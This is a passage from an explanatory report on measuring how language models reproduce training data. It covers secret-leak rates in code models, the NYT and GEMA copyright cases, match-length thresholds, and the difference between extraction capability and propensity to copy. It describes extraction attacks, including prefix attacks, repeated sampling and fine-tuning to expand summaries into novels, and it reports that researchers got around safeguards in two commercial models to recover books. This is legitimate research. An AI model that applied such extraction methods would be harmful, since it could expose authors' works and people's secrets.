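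When the model had only one attempt per prompt, it leaked secrets for at most 0.63% of the malicious prompts and 0.05% of the ordinary ones. With ten attempts per prompt, the newer release leaked secrets for 2.41% of the malicious prompts, 29% more than the older release. For the ordinary prompts, the rate fell from 0.54% in the older release to 0.1% in the newer one. A combined leak rate would have hidden that the newer release leaked more to attackers and less to ordinary users.

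The change in the training data may explain part of the difference. The newer dataset had far fewer code snippets with email addresses or secret keys, but 69% more apparent phone numbers. Rabin and colleagues suspect that the dataset's creators had filtered out the addresses and keys but not the phone numbers.

The two rates are not directly comparable. An attack succeeded only if the model returned the exact item removed from that piece of code, whereas an answer to an ordinary exercise counted as a leak if it contained any sensitive item from the dataset. Ordinary leaks were less common even under this looser rule.

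A request for a secret can be innocent. For example, a programmer who has lost a settings file might ask a model to fill in the missing key. Rabin and colleagues' experiment had no such cases because every prompt was either an attempt to recover a particular secret or an exercise unrelated to secrets.

### Who is responsible for the copy?

Each side in a lawsuit has a reason to describe the prompts in a way that helps its case. Exhibit J of the *New York Times* complaint against OpenAI contains GPT-4's copies of the newspaper's articles. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of going to "elaborate lengths to intentionally manipulate prompts in order to manufacture forced regurgitation". Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the newspaper, replied in 2024 that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

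The *Times* prompted the model with the openings of its articles, so OpenAI is right that the exhibit is a poor guide to what happens when people ask for original work. But those openings didn't contain the paragraphs that followed, so the newspaper is also right to treat the matching text that came after the openings as evidence that the model had memorized the articles.

The exhibit can't show how hard these results were to get, because a page of successful prompts looks the same however many attempts each one took. To find out, OpenAI asked the judge in March 2026 to order the plaintiffs to hand over the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). It also wanted to question under oath the consultant who had worked on the exhibit.

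A German court has already ruled on similar arguments. GEMA, which manages music rights for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) largely ruled in GEMA's favor. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes the prompts, in which GEMA's lawyers asked "What are the lyrics of" each song, who wrote it, and what its chorus and verses were.

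They put these questions to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and to customized chatbots based on GPT-4o. They had turned off web search in the customized chatbots, and the court found that the chatbot had not searched online for any of the answers. They had also told the customized chatbots to act as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them completely, which made the request more explicit but supplied none of the lyrics.

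OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the copies, and used a riddle to show how a user could do this. The riddle consisted of 13 questions with one-word answers and an instruction to the chatbot to join the answers into a sentence. One question was what six times six is, and another was the surname of the goalkeeper Manuel who won the 2014 World Cup with Germany. The resulting sentence combined lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad", two of the songs in the case.

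The riddle is a good test of the methods described above. It reveals every word of the output, but the two share no run longer than one word, so subtracting the longest common run would remove almost nothing. Comparing lengths works much better. The prompt has about 180 words in German and the output has 13, a ratio of about 0.07, so the user supplied far more information than the model returned.

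LG München I agreed that users can provoke an output, but found GEMA's simple questions nothing like the riddle. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics, and the court found them too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance. It held OpenAI responsible for the copies because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and operated them. A user does not become the person making the copy merely by entering a prompt, but could if they provoke the output.

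However, "What are the lyrics of" a named song is about as clear a request for a copy as anyone can make. These reproductions were requested, and the court still held the operator responsible. The court distinguished simple prompts from provoking ones by how much the user steers the output, not by whether the user wanted the existing lyrics or a new song.

Another of GEMA's prompts comes closer to unrequested copying. The lawyers asked the chatbot for the songs' guitar chords, then asked for the lyrics if it had given only the chords. This suggests that the chatbot sometimes included the lyrics without a separate request. But many chord sheets include the lyrics, so a judge could reasonably say that the user had asked for both.

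The judgment may not stand. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an entry in the law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

Cohen proposes that the company providing a model should pay if the copied work appeared too often in the model's training data, regardless of what the user typed. Experts for each side could inspect the data and testify about it. At present, OpenAI's promise to cover its customers' copyright costs excludes some cases in which a user modified the output or had no right to use the text they entered. Cohen points out that applying such exclusions could require a complicated reconstruction of how the user and the model produced the copy.

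## How long must a match be before coincidence is ruled out?

A user's request doesn't show whether the answer copied anything. A person and a language model can both write "at the end of the day" without copying it from a particular text, but they won't both produce the same 200 words by accident. To tell coincidence from copying, researchers need to find matches, measure them, and set a minimum length.

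### Searching a training corpus

The largest public collections of training text contain trillions of tokens, and reading all of one for every phrase would take far too long. Researchers instead build a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the passage that runs from that position to the end. For the text "the cat and the dog", the sorted passages are "and the dog", "cat and the dog", "dog", "the cat and the dog" and "the dog". Sorting puts the two passages that begin with "the" next to each other, and it does the same for longer phrases in longer texts. To look up a phrase, a program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 43 steps are enough for six trillion tokens.

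A tool called infini-gram builds such lists for very large collections, and another called OLMoTrace uses them to trace a model's answer to training documents. The code for OLMoTrace isn't public, so Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) rebuilt its procedure for *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, a study of copying with and without attacks. Their program handles an output in four steps:

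1. Starting from each token, it finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the training data.
2. It keeps the least common runs, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the output. An output of 256 tokens leaves 13 runs. The program judges how common a run is from the frequencies of its individual tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents that contain each run.
4. It joins overlapping runs if the joined text also occurs in the training data.

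Barmina and colleagues tested the program on 360 texts taken from training documents. It found the exact text every time and the source document 357 times. The other three texts each occurred in more than ten documents.

The index for Dolma 3, the training data of the model OLMo 3, fills 52 terabytes and took at least 60,000 hours of processor time to build. A bigger obstacle is that the method requires the complete training data, which most developers don't release. Researchers who study other models compare outputs with a copy of the web or with a particular book, so text they can't match may still have been in the training data.

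### What each measure counts

Suppose a training document contains this invented passage of 40 words:

> The ferry came in before dawn, carrying eleven passengers, two goats and a piano that nobody had ordered. By noon the passengers had gone home to bed, and the piano stood alone on the quay in the warm summer rain.

A user asks for a new story about an island, and the model writes 50 words:

> The ferry came in before dawn, carrying eleven passengers, two small goats and a piano that nobody had ordered. The mayor blamed the captain, who blamed the goats. That evening the piano stood alone on the quay, and children came from all over town to play it until after dark.

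The longest exact span is ten words, from "The ferry" to "two", because the added word "small" interrupts the match. The next match has eight words, and the one about the quay has seven. The overlap rate is the share of the output's words in matches of at least a chosen minimum length. With a minimum of five words, it is 25 ÷ 50, or 50%. With a minimum of ten words, it drops to 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.

Near-verbatim recall tolerates small changes and measures how much of the original came back. As Barmina and colleagues describe it, the calculation first finds matching blocks, then merges blocks that are close together, and finally discards the short ones. The formula is:

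near-verbatim recall = m ÷ |B|

Here |B| is the number of words in the original, and m is the number of words in the remaining matches, which must come in the same order as in the original. In the example, if we merge blocks separated by a single word and discard anything shorter than ten words, the first two blocks become one block of 18 words and the seven-word block drops out. The recall is then 18 ÷ 40, or 45%.

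The choice of denominator matters a good deal for unrequested copying. The first *Harry Potter* novel has about 77,000 words. If someone asks for a new story and gets 300 words of that novel, near-verbatim recall (the share of the book reproduced) is only 0.4%, although the overlap rate (the share of the output that is copied) may be 100%. Recall is useful for measuring how much of a book a model can reproduce, but the overlap rate is closer to what the user needs to know.

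### Why researchers settled on 50 tokens

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they treat it as evidence of memorization. A match covering the whole invented passage would barely qualify. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who writes that when a model outputs a large and unique enough piece of training data, "the only possible explanation" is that the model has stored it.

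A longer match is less likely to be a coincidence because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. Suppose a model has never encountered a passage but gives each correct next token a probability of 50%. It will produce ten tokens of the passage about once in 1,000 attempts, and 50 tokens about once in a quadrillion. Length is weaker evidence when the text is formulaic. If each correct token has a probability of 99%, the model will produce all 50 tokens about 60% of the time, whether or not it has memorized them.

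Researchers keep the convention strict because they consider a false claim of memorization worse than a missed case. It therefore misses copying that a reader would recognize at once. For example, the *Guardian* and *New York Times* phrases about "a country of contradictions" share only five consecutive words, which is weak evidence of copying by itself.

### Testing the convention on unseen text

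We can check the convention with a negative control, which means running the same test on text outside the model's training data. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether its continuation matched the passage exactly.

| Length of the ending | Reproduced, in training data | Reproduced, not in training data |
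|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% |

At ten tokens, the model produced unseen endings about 24% as often as seen ones. Ordinary predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the matches on training data, though the comparison can't show which ones. A study that tested only training data would have counted them all as memorization. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced 37 of the seen endings and one unseen ending, which was older text that somebody had reused in a new entry.

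These results support the convention, but 50 tokens isn't a natural boundary. Both rates fall gradually as endings get longer, and the rate for unseen text falls faster. Cooper and colleagues therefore prefer to set a threshold for the probability the model gives an ending, chosen so that only about 0.1% of unseen endings exceed it. The threshold is 95% for ten-token endings, but about 0.0009% for 50-token endings, because the model almost never gives a long unseen ending even that much probability.

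After subtracting the expected false positives, they found memorization in 1.06% of the ten-token endings and 2.64% of the 50-token endings. Testing the longer endings revealed more memorization, even though the model output them far less often.

A good negative control is hard to build because new documents often quote old ones. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 supposedly unseen passages. They also used Suzanne Collins's 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* as the control for her earlier *The Hunger Games*. They had to remove the 2025 novel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly encountered. Leaving such text in makes a test too strict, because it raises the score that other passages must exceed.

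### The dispute over five-word matches

A dispute in 2026 shows how much the minimum length can change a result. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) to expand plot summaries into the full text of novels. In one set of experiments, models fine-tuned only on books by Haruki Murakami reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

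Liu and colleagues tested 81 books they had left out of the fine-tuning. They divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize every excerpt at about half its length, keeping the order of the sentences. They then asked the fine-tuned model to write each excerpt from its summary 100 times. They removed any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt. Then, wherever an output shared five or more consecutive words with any part of the book, they marked those words in the book as covered. The score is the share of the book's words that at least one output covered. By this measure, the invented story about the ferry covers 25 of the original's 40 words, or 62.5%.

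Cooper objects that five words are too few to rule out coincidence. For a book with 300 excerpts, the procedure generates 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. Some of it will match common phrases by accident. If a phrase occurs six times in the book, one match covers all six places. A five-word match can also contain fewer than five actual words, since the software counts "don't" as two. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, but no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

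The summaries may also have leaked the wording. Cooper imagines a book that contains "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and a summary in which Frodo and "his companion Sam" decide "to go down to the marsh". A capable model could easily produce the book's eight words from that summary. The trimming step would remove nothing, because the summary and the book don't share five words in a row. The risk was greater for GPT-4o because it had a hidden instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order.

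Cooper's remaining technical objection is that Liu and colleagues never ran the procedure on books published after the models' training. They did fine-tune the models on machine-written stories instead of novels. This lowered the scores, which they took as evidence that the task alone doesn't produce high coverage. But GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after that training, compared with 6.3% before any fine-tuning. Its longest match stayed at 18 words.

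Cooper accepts the long matches as real. The longest is about 460 words, too long for a model to produce from a summary by chance. Cooper also finds it plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a lot of memorized text, but objects to presenting the coverage scores alongside the long matches as if both were equally strong evidence.

What appears to be a revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* contains new analyses of all three problems, although it doesn't mention Cooper's criticism. One gives the lengths of the matches behind the coverage scores:

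| Fine-tuning | 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a different author | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| On the same author | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

For the average book, these figures support Cooper over Liu and colleagues, who argue from them that the coverage doesn't come from short, generic matches. After fine-tuning on a different author, the models covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only about 5.6% of that coverage, or less than 3% of the book, came from matches of 50 words or more.

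The claim is well supported for a few books, though. Matches of at least 50 words, well above the usual minimum, covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

To test for leakage, Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that resembled their excerpts more closely led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they found almost no correlation. But they used only the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper had not blamed leakage for the long matches, so the test does not show whether the summaries supplied the wording of the five-to-nine-word matches, which make up most of the coverage.

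Better evidence against leakage is that 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from an excerpt other than the one summarized in the prompt. A summary of one scene is unlikely to supply 20 consecutive words of another. These matches are also relevant to unrequested copying, because the prompt had not described the scene that the model reproduced.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. When they compared 30 of the books with the models' outputs for unrelated books, coverage averaged 11.1%. The true rate of false matches is probably higher, because those outputs came from summaries with different characters and events. They could share common phrases with a book but were unlikely to contain wording leaked through that book's own summary. Repeating the test with books published after the models' training, each with its own summary, would measure both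 sources of false matches together.

GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.4% on the same prompts and never matched more than 26 words in a row. That average is below the 11.1% that chance produced with the fine-tuned models. The study therefore offers little evidence that people who give such prompts to the model without fine-tuning receive memorized text.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that the outputs could replace the books. Cooper replies that the matches are scattered among other text and often out of order, so putting them together requires a copy of the book. Writing the summaries requires one too. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

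### Completing text that researchers had removed

Even a long match doesn't prove that a particular document was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could reproduce exactly when given the first (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025). They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

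*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with another model, which completed 74.4% of the passages even though its training data did not contain them word for word.

Ken Liu and colleagues found that many of the deleted passages had near-duplicates still in the data. Sometimes the new model could piece a passage together from shorter fragments, and other passages followed an obvious pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted passages that only partly matched, the new model completed only about 1%.

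Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate should count as training data. If a model trained on a copy of the U.S. Constitution with different punctuation can recite the standard text, that is still memorization. Ken Liu and colleagues largely agree about the cause, since they describe some of the deleted passages as effectively still in the data. The experiment is mainly a problem for proving that a developer used one particular copy. It is less of a problem for determining whether a user received existing text, except when the text follows a predictable pattern such as counting.

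The experiment also shows why a failed search proves little. Xinyue Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the book passages that their models had produced. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the search ignored capitalization and punctuation.

### Long matches that are nobody's distinctive work

Some text is so widespread that even a very long match doesn't show whose work the model copied. Barmina and colleagues found that when models wrote without a prompt, most of the training text they reproduced was software licenses, code and templates that occur many times in the data. They also had to exclude outputs that only repeated a symbol on every line, because these matched empty tables in the training data.

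Idioms and scripture cause similar problems. "A bird in the hand is worth two in the bush" has 11 words, enough to count as a match in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* but not under the 50-token convention. The King James version of the Lord's Prayer is long enough to count under both. A model that inserts the prayer into a new story has reproduced memorized text that the user didn't request. But the user would be unlikely to mistake it for new writing, and no living author has lost anything.

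Filtering out common words doesn't solve the problem. OLMoTrace's method multiplies the frequencies of the individual tokens, so the product gets smaller as a passage gets longer. A long software license therefore scores as rare even if it appears in thousands of documents.

Counting the documents that contain a passage works better, but passages from famous novels can also appear in many documents. Xinyue Liu and colleagues found that their models reproduced more of the books that had many ratings on the review site Goodreads, probably in part because people quote those books online. Discarding every widespread passage would therefore remove some of the most valuable copyrighted text. Someone has to look at the matches to separate the novels from texts such as licenses and prayers.

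### Copying without shared wording

All these methods miss a copy that uses different words, such as a reworded suggestion to use a brick as a doorstop. Some newer search tools allow for added, missing or substituted words, but they are unlikely to detect a thorough paraphrase.

In the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* experiments, the ordinary version of GPT-4o produced long paraphrases. Its retelling of the opening of *Coraline* has two elderly former actresses with Highland terriers downstairs and an old man upstairs who claims to be training a mouse circus, but the wording is almost entirely the model's own. The summary it was given had supplied the characters and events, so the retelling is not evidence of memorization. If a user had asked only for a story about a girl in a new house and received the same neighbors, the model would have copied from *Coraline* without being asked to, and a search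 for matching words would still find almost nothing.

CopyBench, a test that Tong Chen and colleagues published in 2024, measures both literal and non-literal reproduction of copyrighted text. Non-literal measures are necessary for fiction, and even more so for music, but they make coincidence harder to rule out. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers tend to use simple measures partly because it is hard to design one that compares meaning without counting general knowledge as memorization. A count of shared plot events would need its own negative control, since many unrelated detective stories have a body, a group of suspects and a final confession.

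## How does what a model can be made to reproduce compare with what it reproduces unprompted?

Researchers can measure a model's capability to reproduce its training data by trying as hard as they can to extract it, or measure its propensity to do so by letting it write without trying to extract anything. Most published figures on memorization measure capability, but someone who asks for a new poem needs to know the propensity.

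### From GPT-2 to the prefix attack

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens with GPT-2. They generated a third with no prompt, a third with no prompt and extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and a third from five to ten tokens of web text. They then ranked the samples by signs of memorization, such as text that the model predicted very well but an ordinary compression program could not shrink much. They inspected 1,800 samples and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed 604 memorized items.

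Carlini and colleagues called this an attack, but only the ranking was designed to find training data. The samples came from letting the model write, so at least 0.1% of them contained memorized text that no prompt was designed to extract. The true rate was probably much higher, because nobody inspected the other 598,200 samples. They also found a memorized passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

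How much GPT-2 reproduced depended heavily on the prompt. It correctly gave the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159", and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

Later researchers mostly used the prefix attack, in which they give a model the opening of a training document and check whether it continues with the original text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, applied it to the GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public, and counted a success if a model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Three things made success more likely:

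- **Duplication.** Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but often reproduced passages that occurred hundreds of times.
- **Model size.** A model ten times as large reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- **Prefix length.** The largest model, with six billion weights, reproduced 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of the original and 65% after 450 tokens.

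These percentages are high because the researchers chose many duplicated passages. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of its training data. They also gave the passages to GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The predictability of the text therefore explains only a small part of the result.

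Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorization, which suggests that duplication is a cause of memorization and not just a sign of popular text. A model trained on deduplicated data reproduced 1.2% of the passages that originally had fewer than 35 copies, compared with 3.6% for a model trained on the original data. Deduplication didn't help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, perhaps because it missed slightly different versions.

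A longer prefix only helps the tester find what a model has stored, while duplication and model size affect what it stores. Few people who want a new story will type 450 tokens of an existing one. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect text that is hard to extract on purpose to be less likely to come out by accident. They cite a report that GitHub's programming assistant Copilot rarely output memorized code unless the prompt contained long excerpts of very similar code.

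### How many attempts does a copy take?

The usual prefix attack gives the model one attempt per passage and always picks the most likely token. Because chatbots often pick tokens at random, the same prompt can produce a passage one time and not the next. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates the chance that a passage appears at least once in several attempts.

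Suppose that one sample reproduces the passage with probability q. The calculation has three steps:

1. One sample fails to reproduce the passage with probability 1 − q.
2. All of n independent samples fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.
3. At least one sample succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.001, a single sample has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the passage. The chance that none of 693 samples contains it is 0.999⁶⁹³, or about 50%, so the chance that at least one does is also about 50%. It takes about 3,000 samples to raise that chance to 95%.

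Researchers can find q by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the passage, so they don't have to generate all these samples. Hayes and colleagues checked this by generating 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed with the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for models that don't have to generate text from left to right.

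The formula gives the same answer whether one attacker makes 693 attempts or 693 users each send the same prompt once. So if enough people send a prompt, one of them can receive a passage that any given user would almost never see.

A single attempt can miss a passage that the model has memorized. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the most likely token matched the original 36 times in a row, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely. The usual test always selects the most likely token, so its output departed from the original there and never returned to it. With random sampling, the model reproduced the whole 50-token ending 16.2% of the time, so four attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of producing it at least once.

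Hayes and colleagues also tested Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, a public dataset in its training data. The usual test extracted 1.3% of the emails. With a very large number of random samples, the figure rose to 9.04%. But a user would have to make more than 17 attempts per email before 1.3% of the emails had a 50% chance of appearing. The usual test can therefore understate how much a persistent attacker could extract and overstate how much an ordinary user would see.

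To check whether the model would eventually produce any email by luck given so many attempts, the researchers also tested emails from a different collection that the model had not encountered. Even with 500,000 attempts per email, only 0.3% of these unseen emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

An attacker can also vary the prompt or try several versions of a model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, by More, Ganesh and Farnadi, found that combining such attempts roughly doubled the amount of text extracted. Any single measurement of how much a model can be made to reproduce is therefore likely to understate how much it has stored.

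### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book, asked it to continue word for word, then kept asking for more. The table shows their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

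| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, while Ahmed and colleagues had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score doesn't show that it had memorized less. The researchers also used different settings for each model, so readers can't use the table to rank the models by risk.

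Claude also produced more than 94% of George Orwell's *1984* and of two books in the public domain, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most experiments with the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. The procedure failed with all four models on a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. This supports the view that the long copies were memorized from training data.

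Asking a model to continue a book word for word is a request for that book. The 95.8% for Claude shows how much of the novel the model had stored, but it does not measure how often the model would have reproduced J. K. Rowling's text when asked for a new story about a school for wizards.

Press coverage has not always distinguished requested from unrequested reproduction. OpenAI has argued in the *New York Times* case that word-for-word reproduction is a rare bug. According to heise's *Autocomplete*, the book experiments contradict this. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that models don't store the text of books, but they can't show whether copying is rare in ordinary use, because the researchers asked for a copy in every prompt.

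### Testing the same models with and without an attack

To compare capability with propensity, researchers need to test the same model both ways and search the same training data for matches. Barmina and colleagues did this with a method they call PropMe. They chose three models whose full training data they could search:

- Comma, a model with seven billion weights, trained on openly licensed English text called Common Pile.
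- DFM Decoder, a version of Comma with further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text and one-third Common Pile.
- OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion weights, trained on a mostly web-based collection called Dolma 3.

They tested each model in five settings:

1. No prompt, apart from the marker that starts every document.
2. One common word, such as "The".
3. An everyday sentence written by volunteers for a public collection.
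4. A sentence close to the training domain, taken from a source the model had not encountered, such as a new Wikipedia article.
5. A prefix attack with the first 50 tokens of a training document.

Barmina and colleagues removed sentences that occur in the training data, because prompting with one could turn an ordinary test into a small prefix attack. For OLMo 3, they discarded 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences.

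They generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens in each setting. They checked DFM Decoder's outputs against its English and Danish data separately, which brought the total to 200,000 searches. The table shows the share of outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens, the usual minimum for evidence of memorization.

| Model and data searched | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Sentence close to training domain | Prefix attack |
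|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, English | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, mostly web text | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Prefix attacks produced long matches 11 to 25 times as often as everyday sentences did, and about four to eight times as often as sentences close to the training domain. The rate at which a model can be made to copy therefore greatly overstates how often it copies when prompts resemble normal writing.

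Three of the four rows show more long matches with no prompt at all than under attack, and OLMo 3 produced more than four times as many. A prefix attack on randomly chosen documents therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what a model will reproduce when nobody is attacking it.

Copying is also spread unevenly across prompts, which the averages don't show. Barmina and colleagues generated ten outputs for each opening in the prefix attack. If every opening had given OLMo 3 the same 9% chance of a long match, the formula above predicts at least one match for 61% of openings. The actual figure was 22%, because a minority of openings led to copying repeatedly and most never did in ten attempts. The formula should therefore be applied to each prompt separately, not to an average rate.

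### A score for propensity

Barmina and colleagues summarize each comparison in a score:

PM = p ÷ (p + c)

Here p is the amount of copying in one of the four settings without an attack, and c is the amount under the prefix attack. A score of 0.5 means that the two amounts are equal. A score of 0 means that copying appeared only under attack or not at all, and a score of 1 means that it appeared only without an attack.

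For OLMo 3 with no prompt, p was 0.025 and c was 0.009. Both figures measure near-verbatim recall, calculated here as the share of the output that matches a training document, averaged over all the documents the search retrieved. The score is 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.009), or about 0.74. With everyday sentences as input, the same model scored 0.20. Propensity therefore depends on both the model and the kind of input, so a claim that a model "has a low propensity to copy" is incomplete unless the input is specified.

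The score is relative, so it can't show how common copying is. If one model copies in 10% of ordinary outputs and 20% of attacked ones, and another copies in 0.1% and 0.2%, both score 0.33, although the first model's users receive copies 100 times as often. Barmina and colleagues therefore recommend reporting p and c alongside the score.

The score also depends on how strong the attack is. In the GPT-Neo experiments, the largest model reproduced about twice as many passages when the prefix grew from 50 to 450 tokens. If a longer prefix doubled c for OLMo 3, its score without a prompt would drop from 0.74 to about 0.58, with no change in what the model writes on its own. Two laboratories could compare their scores only if they used the same attack. For someone deciding whether to publish a chatbot's poem, p alone is more useful.

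Counting very short matches can also make a model appear to copy more without an attack than under one. When Barmina and colleagues counted every output that occurred in full somewhere in the training data, DFM Decoder scored 0.61 on English text with everyday sentences. Many of these outputs were as short as "Thank you!", and the score fell to 0 when the researchers counted only matches of at least 50 tokens.

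### Why models copy so much without a prompt

The rates without a prompt are high partly because unprompted models tend to produce the kinds of documents that were common in their training data. About 82% of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs looked like code, which is repetitive and widely copied. Excluding these code-like outputs lowers the share of unprompted outputs with a long match from 41.4% to 8.7%. With the same exclusion, the rate under the prefix attack is 6.3%.

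Barmina and colleagues examined 100 matched outputs from each setting, favoring full and long matches. Of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs, 72 were coding exercises or other code. About half of Comma's were licenses and code, and many of the rest were templated web pages. DFM Decoder often reproduced standard notices of sales, auctions and probate cases from Danish newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries.

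A prompt can also lead a model to reproduce standard text without containing any of it. Sentences in an academic style sometimes led to the license notice of an open-access journal, and everyday sentences sometimes led to Bible passages. In these cases the prompt created a context in which the copied text often occurs. This may explain why sentences close to the training domain produced more long matches than everyday ones.

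How much English training data DFM Decoder reproduced depended heavily on how its output started. Without a prompt, it mostly wrote Danish, so only 1.9% of its outputs had a long match with that data. Prompting it with a single English word raised the rate to 6.5%. The English text was already in the model's weights, but the model could reproduce it only after it began writing English.

Duplication also explains part of the copying. Barmina and colleagues found that the prefix attack on Comma returned the true next 50 tokens 0.9% of the time for passages that occurred once in the training data and 48.5% of the time for passages that occurred at least ten times. The second figure comes from only 26 passages, and with OLMo 3 the rate for passages with at least ten copies was only 2.8%. More copies make memorization more likely, but the number of copies alone doesn't predict it well.

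Duplication and code can't account for all of the reproduction. Without a prompt, 6.6% of Comma's outputs contained a long match whose first 50 tokens occur only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% under attack. For DFM Decoder's Danish text, the rates were 4.6% and 3.8%. Unprompted output can therefore include rare text as well as licenses that thousands of people have copied.

The prefix attack also produced much unrequested text. Between 9.0% and 13.6% of its outputs contained a long match, but only 1.0% to 2.2% gave the true next 50 tokens of the document the prefix came from. Barmina and colleagues conclude that most of the long matches came from other documents. A test that checks only for the expected continuation would have missed them, as it would miss most unrequested copying.

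Further training on mostly new material only slightly reduced how much old text the model reproduced. When Comma and DFM Decoder, its further-trained version, were given the same English openings, long matches fell from 13.6% for Comma to 11.4% for DFM Decoder. The further training was 1.5% as long as Comma's original training, and a third of it repeated the old data.

### How far the results apply to chatbots

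All three models are base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Barmina and colleagues warn that this further training could make copying either more or less common. It also changes how a model responds to a prompt. A chatbot treats "Write a poem about spring flowers" as an instruction, while a base model treats it as the start of a document, which might continue with a list of other classroom exercises.

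The sentences in the experiment were not real user prompts. Most of them asked for nothing, so the matches were unrequested only in the loose sense that nobody had asked for an existing text. The experiment also left out prompts that mention a document's topic, title or author without quoting it. Chatbot users often write such prompts, and the copying rate for them could lie anywhere between the rates for ordinary sentences and for prefix attacks.

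## How often do ordinary prompts bring out existing text or images?

Aerni and colleagues gave chatbots tasks that the experiments with base models left out, such as writing a fictional letter, a tutorial or a film review. Hardly any of their prompts asked for an existing text, so their results are closer to what people get when they ask for something new.

### Searching chatbot answers for web text

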